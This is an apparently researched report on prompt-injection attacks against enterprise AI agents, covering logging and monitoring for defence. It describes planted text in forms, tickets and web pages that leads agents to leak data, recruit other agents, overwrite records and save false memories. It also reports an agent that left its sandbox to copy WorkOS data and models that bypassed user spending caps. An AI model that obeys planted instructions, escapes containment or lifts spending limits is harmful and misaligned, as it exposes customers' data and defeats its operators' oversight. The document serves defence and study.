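| ForcedLeak (September 2025) | Public lead form | Contacts, sales pipeline, internal communications | Image | Salesforce enforced Trusted URLs and secured an expired domain |
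| ShareLeak (April 2026) | Public form | Company data open to the agent | Email | Microsoft issued a patch |
| PipeLeak (April 2026) | Public form | Company data open to the agent | Email | OECD reports a patch; Salesforce pointed to configuration |
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Link the employee clicks | Emails, files, meeting details, login codes | Outbound web request | Microsoft repaired its service |
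| SalesBleed (September 2026) | Public lead form | Accounts, contacts and other sales records | Image or Slack preview | Salesforce repaired Trusted URLs and added checks on Slack posts |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Email | Emails, chats and files | Image, saved file or code | Microsoft made three separate repairs |

The table has no column for harm because no harm was reported in any of these cases. This is only partly reassuring. A vendor can search its own logs for a known technique, and Microsoft presumably did so before making its statement on EchoLeak. Statements by the researchers are weaker evidence because researchers usually know only about their own tests.

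The cases are also a poor sample of attacks in general. Security vendors found all of them, and they publish the attempts that succeed, not the emails that Copilot's classifier stopped. The table therefore shows that determined researchers could repeatedly get past the safeguards, but not how often the safeguards work.

### Why similar flaws came back

Most of the documented repairs changed how data could leave. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce restricted the web addresses an agent could use, but the agent still read strangers' enquiries and could still open customer records. PipeLeak then sent data out by email, and SalesBleed exploited a flaw in the address restriction. Salesforce's first repair was still worth making, because it forced later attackers to find a new method.

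Microsoft's assistant also gained new ways to send data out as it gained features. In ReLeak, displaying images, writing files and running code, all useful to employees, each became an outbound channel. The entry point and the private data were the same in all three cases, so Microsoft had three attack paths to close. Its September repair closed one, and an attacker who knew either of the others could still have used it for another 55 days.

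Lists of approved destinations can also fail because they cover only the address a request goes to, and an approved service may pass the request on to somewhere else. EchoLeak and the image version of ReLeak both sent data through Microsoft services that Copilot was allowed to contact. ForcedLeak used an approved domain whose registration had lapsed. A company that maintains such a list has to know what each approved service does with a request, and check from time to time that the same organisation still owns each address.

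Blocking planted text before it reaches the agent would protect all the exits at once, but this has proved difficult. Ravia notes that classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce, and that planted instructions can be written on almost any subject and in almost any tone or language. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak chains. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

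That verdict is understandable, but Cato's evidence doesn't quite establish it. Three successful attacks by a team that already knew the product well don't show whether attacking it had become harder. It would help to know how many attempts the researchers made in 2025 and in 2026, and how many Microsoft's filters caught. Some of the apparent recurrence also comes from more people looking for flaws. Zenity and the former Aim team both returned to kinds of product they had attacked before, and both could win customers by finding flaws.

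### The vendors' side

The vendors reasonably concentrate on the ways data can leave, because they can often restrict these without defeating the product's purpose. A rule about web addresses also works the same way every time, unlike a model's resistance to planted text, which varies with the wording.

Online software also has the advantage that its vendor can repair it for every customer at once. Microsoft and Salesforce customers had nothing to install to fix EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, whereas a company that runs software on its own servers may take months to install a patch.

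Salesforce's argument that PipeLeak depended on configuration has some merit, because customers decide which records an agent can read and whether it can send email. For instance, if the agent in SalesBleed had had access only to leads, planted text could not have made it look up existing customers' deal sizes.

But many customers keep the default settings. Web-to-Lead is a standard feature, and Zenity says a typical General CRM deployment can reach accounts and contacts. If the usual configuration is unsafe, the vendor shares responsibility for it. The argument also applies only to agents that customers set up themselves. In EchoLeak, the customer had bought a ready-made assistant, and Ravia could find no setting that would have protected the customer.

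## Published cases in which agents changed records or used other agents

An attacker doesn't need an outbound channel if the agent can change something inside the tenant. Security researchers have demonstrated attacks in which an agent copies a confidential record to a place where the attacker can read it, replaces a customer's address, lowers a price, or saves a false instruction that affects its later work. In 2026, attackers used an AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, a rare case with real victims.

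### A support ticket that brought in a second agent

In November 2025 AppOmni published Aaron Costello's test of ServiceNow's Now Assist agents. According to CyberScoop, the same research led to the discovery of BodySnatcher. Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and categorises IT support tickets, and the other can read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

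The ordinary user filed a ticket with instructions planted in its description. When the administrator asked the first agent to process the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and brought in the second agent, which had the tools to carry them out. The agents then copied the description of another ticket, which the ordinary user had no right to read, into the user's own ticket, where the user could open and read it.

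No data left the tenant, and the access checks worked as designed. The administrator may read and edit both tickets, and ordinary users may read their own. On this platform, access to text depends on the record that holds it, so anyone who could read the less restricted ticket could also read the text copied into it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the tenant could send email, to send out the contents of records. AppOmni does not report how often the attacks worked.

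### The three default settings

Now Assist agents can use each other to complete tasks even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery. A background component, the orchestrator, looks for the agent best suited to a task. Most users and even administrators don't know the orchestrator exists.

Discovery depends on three settings, and all three allowed it by default. The language model has to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose at the time did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that share a chat channel. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow does when someone publishes it.

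An agent's own tool list therefore puts no firm limit on what planted text can achieve. If the discoverable agents in a team have the tool sets *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, text that any one of them reads could lead to the use of any tool in

*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ.

ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) gives a default maximum of 20 tools per agent, so one ticket could reach up to 100 tools through a team of five agents. A company that reviewed only the agent that categorises tickets would have found little risk, because it would not have checked the other agents' tools.

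### Why the run had an administrator's authority

By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of the user who invokes them. This gives no protection when a user with more access invokes an agent on text written by someone with less. The usual test for a confused deputy compares the agent's access with its user's. It would have found nothing wrong in this case, because the administrator could open the protected ticket. The test needed to compare the agent's access with that of the person who wrote the instructions.

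Allowing only administrators to invoke the agents didn't help either. ServiceNow points out that an agent's access list controls only who may invoke it, not what it can access while running. In Costello's test, the restriction meant that every run had an administrator's authority.

ServiceNow has since narrowed this authority. Its December 2025 release made role masking a required setting, according to Chen, who works for the company. Role masking supplies the lists of approved roles, *W* and *A*, in the formula *R* ∩ *W* ∩ *A*. Without it, agents inherit all of the invoker's roles. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* (2026) rates this as a medium security risk. The release came weeks after AppOmni's study, though ServiceNow may have planned it earlier.

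A mask that leaves out the administrator role should prevent an agent from giving that role to someone else, but it might not prevent the copying, because an agent that processes support tickets needs a role that can read them.

### Flaw or misconfiguration?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and The Hacker News reported that the company updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Costello partly agreed, saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings, which he found more alarming.

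ServiceNow has a decent case for its position. Customers want agents that can hand work to each other, and they can change every setting involved. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only when the agents' tools run without a person's approval. The setting that makes whole workflows run autonomously, overriding the customer's choices for individual tools, is off by default. Removing discovery would also have penalised customers whose agents read only text from trusted staff.

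But a misconfiguration usually means that the customer departed from the recommended settings, and ServiceNow itself had chosen these defaults. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* describes the agents as vulnerable "when configured incorrectly". That fairly describes a powerful tool that a customer has allowed to run unattended, but not the three discovery settings. The advice to supervise agents also fits awkwardly with what ServiceNow sells, since the same article covers the launch of an autonomous service-desk agent that resets passwords and unlocks accounts.

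The strongest reason to call this a flaw is that a user read a ticket the tenant's access rules were supposed to keep from them. In conventional software, few security teams would accept "it's intended" as an explanation. "Insecure default" is probably the fairest description, since it doesn't require any component to have malfunctioned.

Whether a problem is called a flaw or a risky setting affects who fixes it, because the vendor fixes a flaw but each customer has to find and change a risky setting itself. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products at MIT, lists AppOmni's study as risk research, not as an incident.

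### How often an attack passes between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured this kind of spread in a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator divides the work among five specialists, which retrieve documents, run code, analyse results, check compliance and write the output. In one example of a possible attack, the compliance agent reads a tool's response containing a planted instruction to approve everything. It sends its approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the compliance agent and passes the approval on without rechecking it.

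The researchers tested 14 attack methods with 50 planted texts each. An attempt counted as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted scope, despite instructions to refuse unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters or acts | Average success rate | Range across methods |
|---|---|---|
| User's message to the orchestrator | 19% | 16–22% |
| Results returned by tools | 43% | 38–48% |
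| Messages between agents | 31% | 26–36% |
| Orchestrator's handling of tasks and results | 28% | 24–32% |

Attacks succeeded least often, 16% of the time, when users' messages tried to redefine the task partway through. Attacks placed in responses from outside services' APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, succeeded 44% of the time. A company that filters only what users type would therefore be guarding the route where these attacks succeeded least often.

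Messages between agents, which succeeded 31% of the time, never pass through a filter that checks only text entering the system. The figure may not be an outsider's chance of success, however. Paul and Nandy define most of these methods as starting with an agent that is already compromised or carrying injected instructions. If the 31% assumes that first step, an outsider who starts with a tool's response has to succeed twice. With independent steps and average rates, the chance would be about

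0.43 × 0.31 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%.

Some design choices push the rates up. The researchers ran each method on three models and reported the highest of the three results. If all three models had a true rate of 25% and their results were independent, the highest of three scores from 50 attempts each would average about 30%. The researchers also rewrote planted texts that failed in early rounds. But they then stopped changing the texts, and attackers who kept adapting could succeed more often.

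The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. Developers have since released models that are much more resistant to planted text, although some recent ones still fail often in PromptArmor's results. The gap between tool results and users' messages is too large to be chance, but it could reflect the particular instructions the researchers gave their agents. The difference between 31% and 28% is too small to rank those two routes.

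The rate measured in one finance system can't be applied to ServiceNow or Salesforce, where agents have different tools, approvals and ways of passing on work. But the study is evidence that Costello's result isn't limited to one product, because attacks also spread between agents in a system built on other software and tested with three other models.

### Overwriting customers' contact details

In August 2025, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Salesforce Einstein that needed only one assistant. Zenity's *Prompt Mines* describes how an outsider could corrupt a company's customer records through a public support form or email address. Salesforce turns each message into a support case, and many companies accept these messages without a login.

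Salesforce had designed Einstein to reduce the danger of planted text. Unlike most agents, Einstein displayed the results of its tool calls on the employee's screen without having the model read them, although this made the assistant less useful. But the results stayed in the conversation's context, so the model read them if the employee asked a follow-up question. In the demonstration, an employee asked for the open cases and then asked about the first one. The model then read the planted text, and Einstein overwrote every customer's contact details.

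The attack worked only if the company had allowed Einstein to change records. Einstein came with no actions for doing this, but an administrator needed only two clicks to add Salesforce's standard action for updating a customer's contact details. The action had a sensible purpose, but the permission needed to correct one customer's address also allowed Einstein to replace everyone's.

The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes an attack in which Einstein replaced customers' email addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled. Each new address contained the original in encoded form, so the attacker could tell who each message was meant for. The hijacked run didn't have to send any data out, because the company's staff would send their messages to the attacker whenever they wrote to a customer.

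Sources conflict on whether Salesforce fixed the problem. Zenity wrote that the attack still worked and that Salesforce gave no timeline for a repair. Salesforce told SecurityWeek (*Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*) that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 and tested the repair. Zenity may have written its account before then. Salesforce's statement is more precise, but it covers only "the specific issue". Any agent that reads strangers' cases and can edit records still has the combination of abilities that the attack used.

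### Prices and payments

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a simpler attack on an agent that handles travel bookings. Tenable, which sells security for AI systems, built the agent itself and gave it invented customer data. Customers could ask the agent to change a trip's dates or the number of guests. The agent's permission to edit bookings also covered their prices, and Tenable's researchers got it to reduce the price of a $1,000 trip to $0.

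The attacker was the customer in the conversation, who prompted the agent directly rather than planting text for it to find. The agent's written instructions were meant to restrict it, but its permissions did not separate fields that a customer may choose from fields that only the company should set. Tenable had built the agent, so there was no Microsoft repair to report. Tenable recommends limiting an agent's edits to specific fields, even if the company has to split its data to do so.

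The test shows that a price can change, but it doesn't show that a company would lose $1,000. A separate payment system might reject the booking, or an employee might question it. But a payment system that charges whatever the booking record shows would charge the false price.

Spending limits have a similar weakness when the agent can alter them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies in order to lift spending caps. A cap works best in a system the agent has no permission to change.

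An attacker may be able to divert a payment without altering any record. In another of Zenity's 2025 demonstrations, a user asked Google's Gemini for a customer's bank account number and got the attacker's instead. The user might then have sent the money to the attacker, and a later check of the company's customer records would still have found the correct number. Google told SecurityWeek that it had deployed defences that fix this type of issue.

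### Instructions that stay in memory

The planted text in the Einstein demonstration lasted for one conversation. An instruction that gets into an assistant's long-term memory can last much longer.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three weaknesses, one of which allowed such an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, it returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's text to its memory of the user, where the text could influence every later conversation. In one example, Varonis planted a claim that a known software flaw posed no risk, which might have led an employee who relied on Copilot's advice to put off an urgent repair.

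Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove the instruction. These standard responses to account theft cut off the attacker's access, which this attacker no longer needed. The user can delete the instruction in Copilot's memory settings, so Varonis exaggerates when it describes it as "persisting forever". But few users would know to look there, and Varonis says saving the text created no log entry that security software would flag.

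TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* lists the three weaknesses as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis reported them in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed its service on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign of criminal use. A fix that blocks new entries would not by itself delete an instruction that Copilot had already saved.

Business products can have the same weakness. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, covers attacks on memory in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. Microsoft has patched those flaws too (CVE-2026-24299). ServiceNow's agents have long-term memory off by default, so its customers face this risk only if they turn it on.

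### Why changes are hard to notice and undo

Attackers harmed Instagram users through an assistant that could change account details. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that outsiders had exploited an AI-assisted account recovery tool. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers could ask Meta's support assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and the assistant then sent a password reset code to that address.

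The Decoder attributes the breach to a faulty recovery tool that sent password reset links to unverified addresses. The model's compliance was therefore only part of the problem, since a tool that checked who owned the account would have blocked the request. Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the links and made affected users reset their passwords.

The breach affected 20,225 people, according to the filing with the Maine Attorney General (2026). It began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. Instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram that day, so publicity may have alerted Meta before its own monitoring did. The breach was in a consumer service, but business agents also change email addresses and reset passwords.

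Such delays happen partly because a false record can look like any other. An attacker's email address is a valid address, and $0 is a valid price for a cancelled or complimentary trip. The change also comes from an account that is allowed to make it. In the Now Assist test, the agents acted with the administrator's authority, and administrators routinely edit tickets.

If every customer in a database suddenly has an email address at the same unfamiliar domain, someone will probably notice within hours. But a change to a single supplier's account might go unnoticed until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

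A leak is worse in one respect, because the company cannot take back data that a thief has already read. It can correct a false record, but first it has to know which records the agent changed and what they contained before. Suppose a hijacked agent overwrites 10,000 contacts on Monday, and the company notices on Friday, after staff have made 400 genuine changes to the same database. Restoring a backup from before the attack would recover the old contacts but erase the staff's changes. Reversing only the agent's edits would keep the staff's changes, but it requires a reliable list of what the agent edited and the earlier values.

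People and other systems may also have acted on the false data before it was corrected. Correcting a supplier's bank details doesn't reverse a payment already made, and restoring a customer's address doesn't recall messages already sent to the attacker. If another program copied the false address before the repair, its next update could restore the false one.

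## What must be logged to reconstruct what an agent did

A company needs a list of what a hijacked agent changed in order to undo the changes, and a record of what the agent read in order to find out how the hijack began. An ordinary audit log may contain neither, because it mainly shows who opened or altered a record and when. If an agent runs as the employee who invoked it, the log may look much as if she had done the work herself.

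For the sales run, such a log might show that a valid user read an enquiry, opened a customer's account and sent an email. The entries would be the same if the agent had copied the note about the late payment into that email.

### The fields that connect the steps

To rebuild a sequence, an investigator needs the following:

- A run identifier that every entry from the same run shares. Without one, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several runs overlap under one user's name.
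- The person or event that started the run, such as an employee's request, an incoming email or a schedule.
- The agent's own identity and version. Its maker may have changed the instructions or tools since the run.
- The authority behind each call, meaning whose credentials the agent used and which roles applied.
- The source of each text the agent read, including whether an outsider could have written it.
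- Each tool call, with its arguments (the inputs the model supplied) and its result. For a change to a record, the log also needs the earlier value.
- Each approval, with the approver's identity and the exact action they approved. In BodySnatcher, the person who confirmed the agent's actions was the attacker, so an entry that recorded only "approved" would have been misleading.
- Calls to other agents, with a link back to the run that made them.

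The table shows how the harmless web-form run might appear in an ordinary log and in a full one. The identifiers are invented.

| Ordinary log | Full log | Question that only the full log answers |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | Run 4817: a sales employee starts the enquiry agent, version 12, with her own permissions | Did a person or an agent do the work? |
| Employee read enquiry | Call 1 returns the enquiry; the message field came from the public web form | When did a stranger's words enter the run? |
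| Employee read customer account | Calls 2 to 5 find the hospital and return its orders, discount and payment note | What confidential data did the agent have when it wrote the email? |
| Employee updated enquiry | Call 6 changes the status from "new" to "qualified" and links the account | What should the company restore if the change was wrong? |
| Employee sent email | Call 7 saves a draft to the address from the form; the employee corrects the delivery date and sends it | Who chose the recipient, and who approved which text? |

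If the agent had leaked the payment note, the full log would show the note in the result of one call and again in the draft email.

Even a full log doesn't establish that a particular text caused a particular tool call, because the model draws on its whole context. An investigator could rerun the same version of the agent with the suspect text removed and compare the outcomes. A model's output varies from run to run, so the investigator would need several reruns, preferably with tools that can't change live records.

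### WorkOS: matching the logs to an outside agent

In October 2026 an agent copied customer records from WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to developers. The agent came from outside and misused a poorly protected internal tool, so this was not a hijack, but the investigation illustrates what a company can and can't learn from its own logs. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) gives most of the timeline.

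| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The agent first gains access to the internal tool's API |
| 30 October | The agent retrieves records in bulk. After it has finished, an employee notices unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS traces the queries to the tool and removes public access |
| 30–31 October | WorkOS secures the tool's login, replaces or revokes credentials for connected services, and restricts its other internally developed tools |
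| 2 November | WorkOS publishes a first notice and begins to tell customers |
| 3–5 November | A security researcher accepts responsibility and supplies evidence, which an independent forensics firm checks |
| 6 November | WorkOS publishes its findings |

The sales team used the tool, which combined data from several systems, to look up accounts. The agent obtained contact details, account histories, product usage data, and excerpts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations.

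The researcher was running cybersecurity tests with ARTEX, the attack framework Storm-0940 also used, when the agent left its isolated environment. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that the company's bulletin omits how the agent got out, which model it used and what safeguards the researcher had in place. The statement that the researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody rests on the researcher's word.

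By its 2 November notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS had identified an AI-assisted attack framework but had not named a source. It placed the incident among recent intrusions by AI agents. The researcher then provided request details, timestamps and traces, which WorkOS and the forensics firm matched to its logs. Without the researcher's account, WorkOS could have taken the same log entries for a thief's.

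WorkOS lists four gaps in its controls:

1. The tool's API was reachable from the internet.
2. The API accepted a predictable credential intended for local development, and the company's controls had not kept that credential out of the live system.
3. The API had no rate limit, so the agent could extract records quickly and in bulk.
4. Monitoring did not detect the agent on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed the activity only after the bulk retrieval had ended.

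The second gap also makes logs less useful, because a credential that anyone could guess doesn't identify who used it. The volume of queries led to the discovery, so an agent that copied the same records slowly might have gone unnoticed for longer. According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual access patterns, and on 3 November it began regularly testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

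### A common format: OpenTelemetry

A company whose agents work across several products has to combine logs from different suppliers, which may use different names for the same field. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording the steps that software takes. As Microsoft explains, OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions set standard names and formats for the recorded details, which makes the data easier to interpret across tools. Microsoft (2025) describes additions to these conventions for multi-agent systems. Its monitoring service supports the additions for agents built with Microsoft's own frameworks and with others such as LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

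OpenTelemetry calls one step a span and a connected set of spans a trace. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, uses this format, and Microsoft (2026) made it generally available on 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *Agent 365 observability concepts* describes a run as a tree of spans with the same trace identifier. Each span is one of four operations: invoking an agent, calling the model, executing a tool or producing the reply. Part of the sales run would look like this:

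```
invoke_agent       process the enquiry
├─ chat            model requests the enquiry
├─ execute_tool    read enquiry
├─ chat            model requests a customer search
├─ execute_tool    find customer
│  ...
└─ output_messages answer to the employee
```

Every span has its own identifier, and every span below the top one also includes its parent's, so an investigator can trace a suspicious email back to the request that began the run. Microsoft's field reference for Agent 365 requires each tool call's name, arguments and result, as well as the calling agent's identifier when one agent calls another. An optional field records whether a person, an event or another agent started the run.

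These fields cover much of the list above, but the reference has no dedicated field for a person's approval, the agent's version, or the author of the text that a tool returned. A developer could put this information in a free-text field, but another company's software wouldn't be built to look for it there. The missing author field is the most serious gap for an investigation of planted text, because the log can show that an agent read a ticket, but investigators have to find out separately who wrote it.

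Some required fields may also hold placeholders. A scheduled run has no caller, so there is no caller's network address to record. Microsoft tells developers to enter a stable value such as 0.0.0.0 instead of leaving the field empty. An investigator who doesn't know this could waste time looking for a common source behind unrelated runs.

Microsoft defines a run as one user message and one reply, so a longer job can produce several traces. A conversation identifier joins these traces, but it wouldn't necessarily connect an instruction that an agent saved to memory in March with the harm it caused in a different conversation in May. To make that connection, each memory entry would need a link to the run that created it.

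### What Microsoft and Salesforce record

Microsoft spreads its records over several systems. One of them, its compliance product Purview, automatically logs use of Microsoft's own copilots when a company has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft, an entry can include the files and emails the assistant accessed, the type of access, the agent's name and version, and the model. It also has a true-or-false field for whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in each resource. This field can help an investigator, but "false" means only that the detector found nothing, and Microsoft's filters missed the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak.

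For agents built in Copilot Studio, the Purview audit entry contains an identifier for the conversation but not its text. Microsoft stores the text separately, and a second Purview tool tries to retrieve it. Some channels are not logged at all. Agent 365 can audit more interactions, which Microsoft says include agents' exchanges with people, tools and other agents.

Salesforce organises its record of an Agentforce session by conversation turn. It says the record captures the user's input, the planner's decisions, the actions, the model gateway's inputs and outputs, errors and the final output. The fields in Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction DMO* include the participant who initiated the session, the previous interaction and an identifier for tracing work across systems.

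A newer feature, Agent Platform Tracing, shows the steps that an action sets off. In an example from Salesforce (2026), an action failed even though the workflow it called ran successfully. The workflow's name suggested that it created a record, but the trace showed a database search that returned nothing. After a hijack, such detail would help a company tell attempted changes from completed ones.

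| | Microsoft Agent 365 | Salesforce Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| What joins the steps | Conversation, trace and parent identifiers | Session, previous-interaction and trace identifiers |
| Who or what started the work | User's identifier; optional label for person, agent or event | Participant who initiated the session |
| Tool calls | Arguments and results are required, but security staff can't query them directly in Defender's advanced hunting | Actions appear in the session trace; database operations appear in the platform trace |
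| What the customer must arrange | At least one user with a suitable licence | Data Cloud, Salesforce's data platform, to export or rebuild full sessions |

Defender, Microsoft's security product, can find every run that used the email tool, but it can't search the tool's arguments to find the runs that sent mail to a particular address. Microsoft says it may make such fields searchable later.

If nobody in the tenant has an assigned Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence, Microsoft discards the incoming records but still returns a success code. A developer who checks only that code would believe the logging works.

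Salesforce's evidence is also scattered. According to Salesforce, a tool that rebuilds one session for an investigator draws on 24 types of data object, though it typically takes only 10 to 30 seconds for a session of 15 turns. The export in OpenTelemetry format joins the data in advance, but Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* still labels it a beta feature. The data may also arrive late. Salesforce's training exercise *Analyze Agentforce Audit Logs* has administrators turn on several settings and says the data takes about 60 minutes to appear after each interaction.

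ServiceNow customers can use Costello's support-ticket attack to check whether their logs are detailed enough. A useful record would identify the author of each piece of text, link both agents' calls to one run, and show which ticket the copied text came from. If the log listed only the administrator's name and a ticket update, the attack would look like routine support work.

### When entries are missing

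Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file for a user without recording the access in the audit log. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed the fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could trigger the fault deliberately, but that it could also happen by chance. A company investigating a departing employee might have found no record of the files the employee had seen through Copilot.

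Microsoft classified the fault as important and told Korman a full fix would be out on 17 August. It assigned no CVE number because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *Microsoft's Copilot falsified access logs for months* (2025) reports that Microsoft did not inform those affected. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of Zenity had found and disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

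Correcting how Copilot writes new log entries doesn't restore the missing ones. Microsoft could reasonably say that customers didn't need to act to stay protected, but customers still needed to know that their existing logs might be incomplete, particularly if they used them as evidence or to meet legal duties. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) notes no specific harm from the fault, though missing entries would make such harm hard to find.

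Some changes to agents also went unlogged. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in August and September 2025 Microsoft's log omitted four kinds of administrative event listed in its documentation. These were sharing an agent, publishing it, changing its authentication and changing its detailed logging. Datadog sells monitoring software, but anyone with a test tenant could repeat its test by making each change, waiting 24 hours and searching for the entry.

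Microsoft repaired all four by 5 October. In November, Datadog found that two of them, the changes to authentication and to detailed logging, were again missing or appeared only occasionally. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Both companies' findings may be accurate, since an intermittent fault can appear in one tenant and not another. A customer can find out whether its own tenant is affected only by testing, and should repeat the test because the first repair didn't last.

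Some logging gaps depend on which type of agent an administrator changes. *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (Asböck, 2026) found audit log entries for blocking a custom agent and for disabling third-party agents across the tenant. It found none for Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even after an administrator blocked them through Agent 365.

### Storage, privacy and sensitive text

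Full logs take up far more space than ordinary ones, partly because the model receives its earlier context again at each step. Suppose each of *n* steps adds *c* characters of text. A log that saves the whole context every time stores

*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *cn*(*n* + 1)/2

characters, while a log that saves each new piece once stores *cn*. For a run of 20 steps, the first log is 10.5 times as large. Saving each text once and referring to it by an identifier avoids most of this cost without losing information.

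Prices also affect what companies record. Salesforce no longer charges Agentforce customers by usage for its observability tools. Microsoft includes auditing of its own copilots in its standard service. It charges by the record to audit other companies' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days.

The time limit on keeping logs matters because a company may discover an attack late. Salesforce's *Architecting AI Agent Auditing Systems in Agentforce* describes how engineers built an early version of the company's audit system around a contractual 30-day retention window. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram account takeovers, so a log that went back only 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of that attack.

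Keeping everything for longer creates a second store of confidential data. Tool results can contain customers' addresses, contracts and login codes, and staff who can read the log might not have permission to open the original records. Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* states that data masking, which replaces sensitive details before a prompt reaches the model, is currently disabled for agents, so saved prompts may contain those details in full. Bot Mutiny also lists a case in which an attack on a supplier of Warp, a software development tool, exposed agents' logs.

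Microsoft advises developers to redact sensitive content and keep secrets such as passwords out of the recorded fields. Some software, such as a framework documented on Mintlify, has a separate setting for recording sensitive data. Customers of Microsoft's Copilot Studio can set the retention period for user and agent text to zero days. This protects employees' privacy, but an investigator can then see a conversation's identifier and not its text.

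A company can reduce this conflict by keeping the structural fields for a year or more and the full text for a shorter period, under tighter access rules. It can also keep a hash of each text, a short fingerprint computed from the content. An investigator who later finds a suspicious email can hash it and check whether the agent read exactly that message. Hashing is less suitable for short values such as phone numbers, because anyone with the log could try every possible number until one matched.

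The full text in the logs may also include instructions the attacker planted. If a company uses another agent to search its logs, that agent will read those instructions too, so it should have no outbound channel and no permission to change records.

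## How monitoring can detect a hijacked agent

Investigators can reconstruct a hijack from a full log, but first the hijacked run has to be found among thousands of others. Researchers have built detectors that apply fixed rules, compare a run with the agent's usual behaviour, use a second model to judge each action, or test whether the agent would still take an action without the outside text. Several catch most hijacks in published tests, but their false-positive rates matter more in practice because nearly every run they examine will be harmless.

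### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and attackers hijack 10 of them. A detector that catches 95% of hijacks will find 9.5 a day on average. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless runs. Analysts will receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1% are actual hijacks.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of runs that attackers hijack, *d* the share of hijacks the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

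precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 109 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 19.5 | 49% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the alarms in the top row would take 168 hours a day and those in the bottom row a little over three. Catching every hijack instead of 95% would barely change the top row. Ten hijacks is only an illustrative figure, and with fewer, the precision would be even lower.

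Most published tests contain a far larger share of attacks than the example above. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. *ADR* (2026), which presents a detection system for companies' agents, describes the imbalance in a benchmark with 13.9% malicious tasks as realistic for enterprises, though that share is nearly 1,400 times the one in the example. A test needs many attacks to measure the detection rate, but the precision it measures doesn't apply to a workplace where attacks are rare.

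Small tests also can't establish a very low false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Each test in the studies described below used fewer than 1,000 harmless runs.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a yes-or-no test of the name and inputs of each tool call, and sometimes of a label showing where a piece of text came from. A company might set an alert for an email to a recipient it has never written to, a query that returns more than 500 records, or any outbound action after the agent has read outside text. Software can check such rules almost instantly, so they can be used to block a call as well as raise an alarm. An analyst can also see at once why a rule fired.

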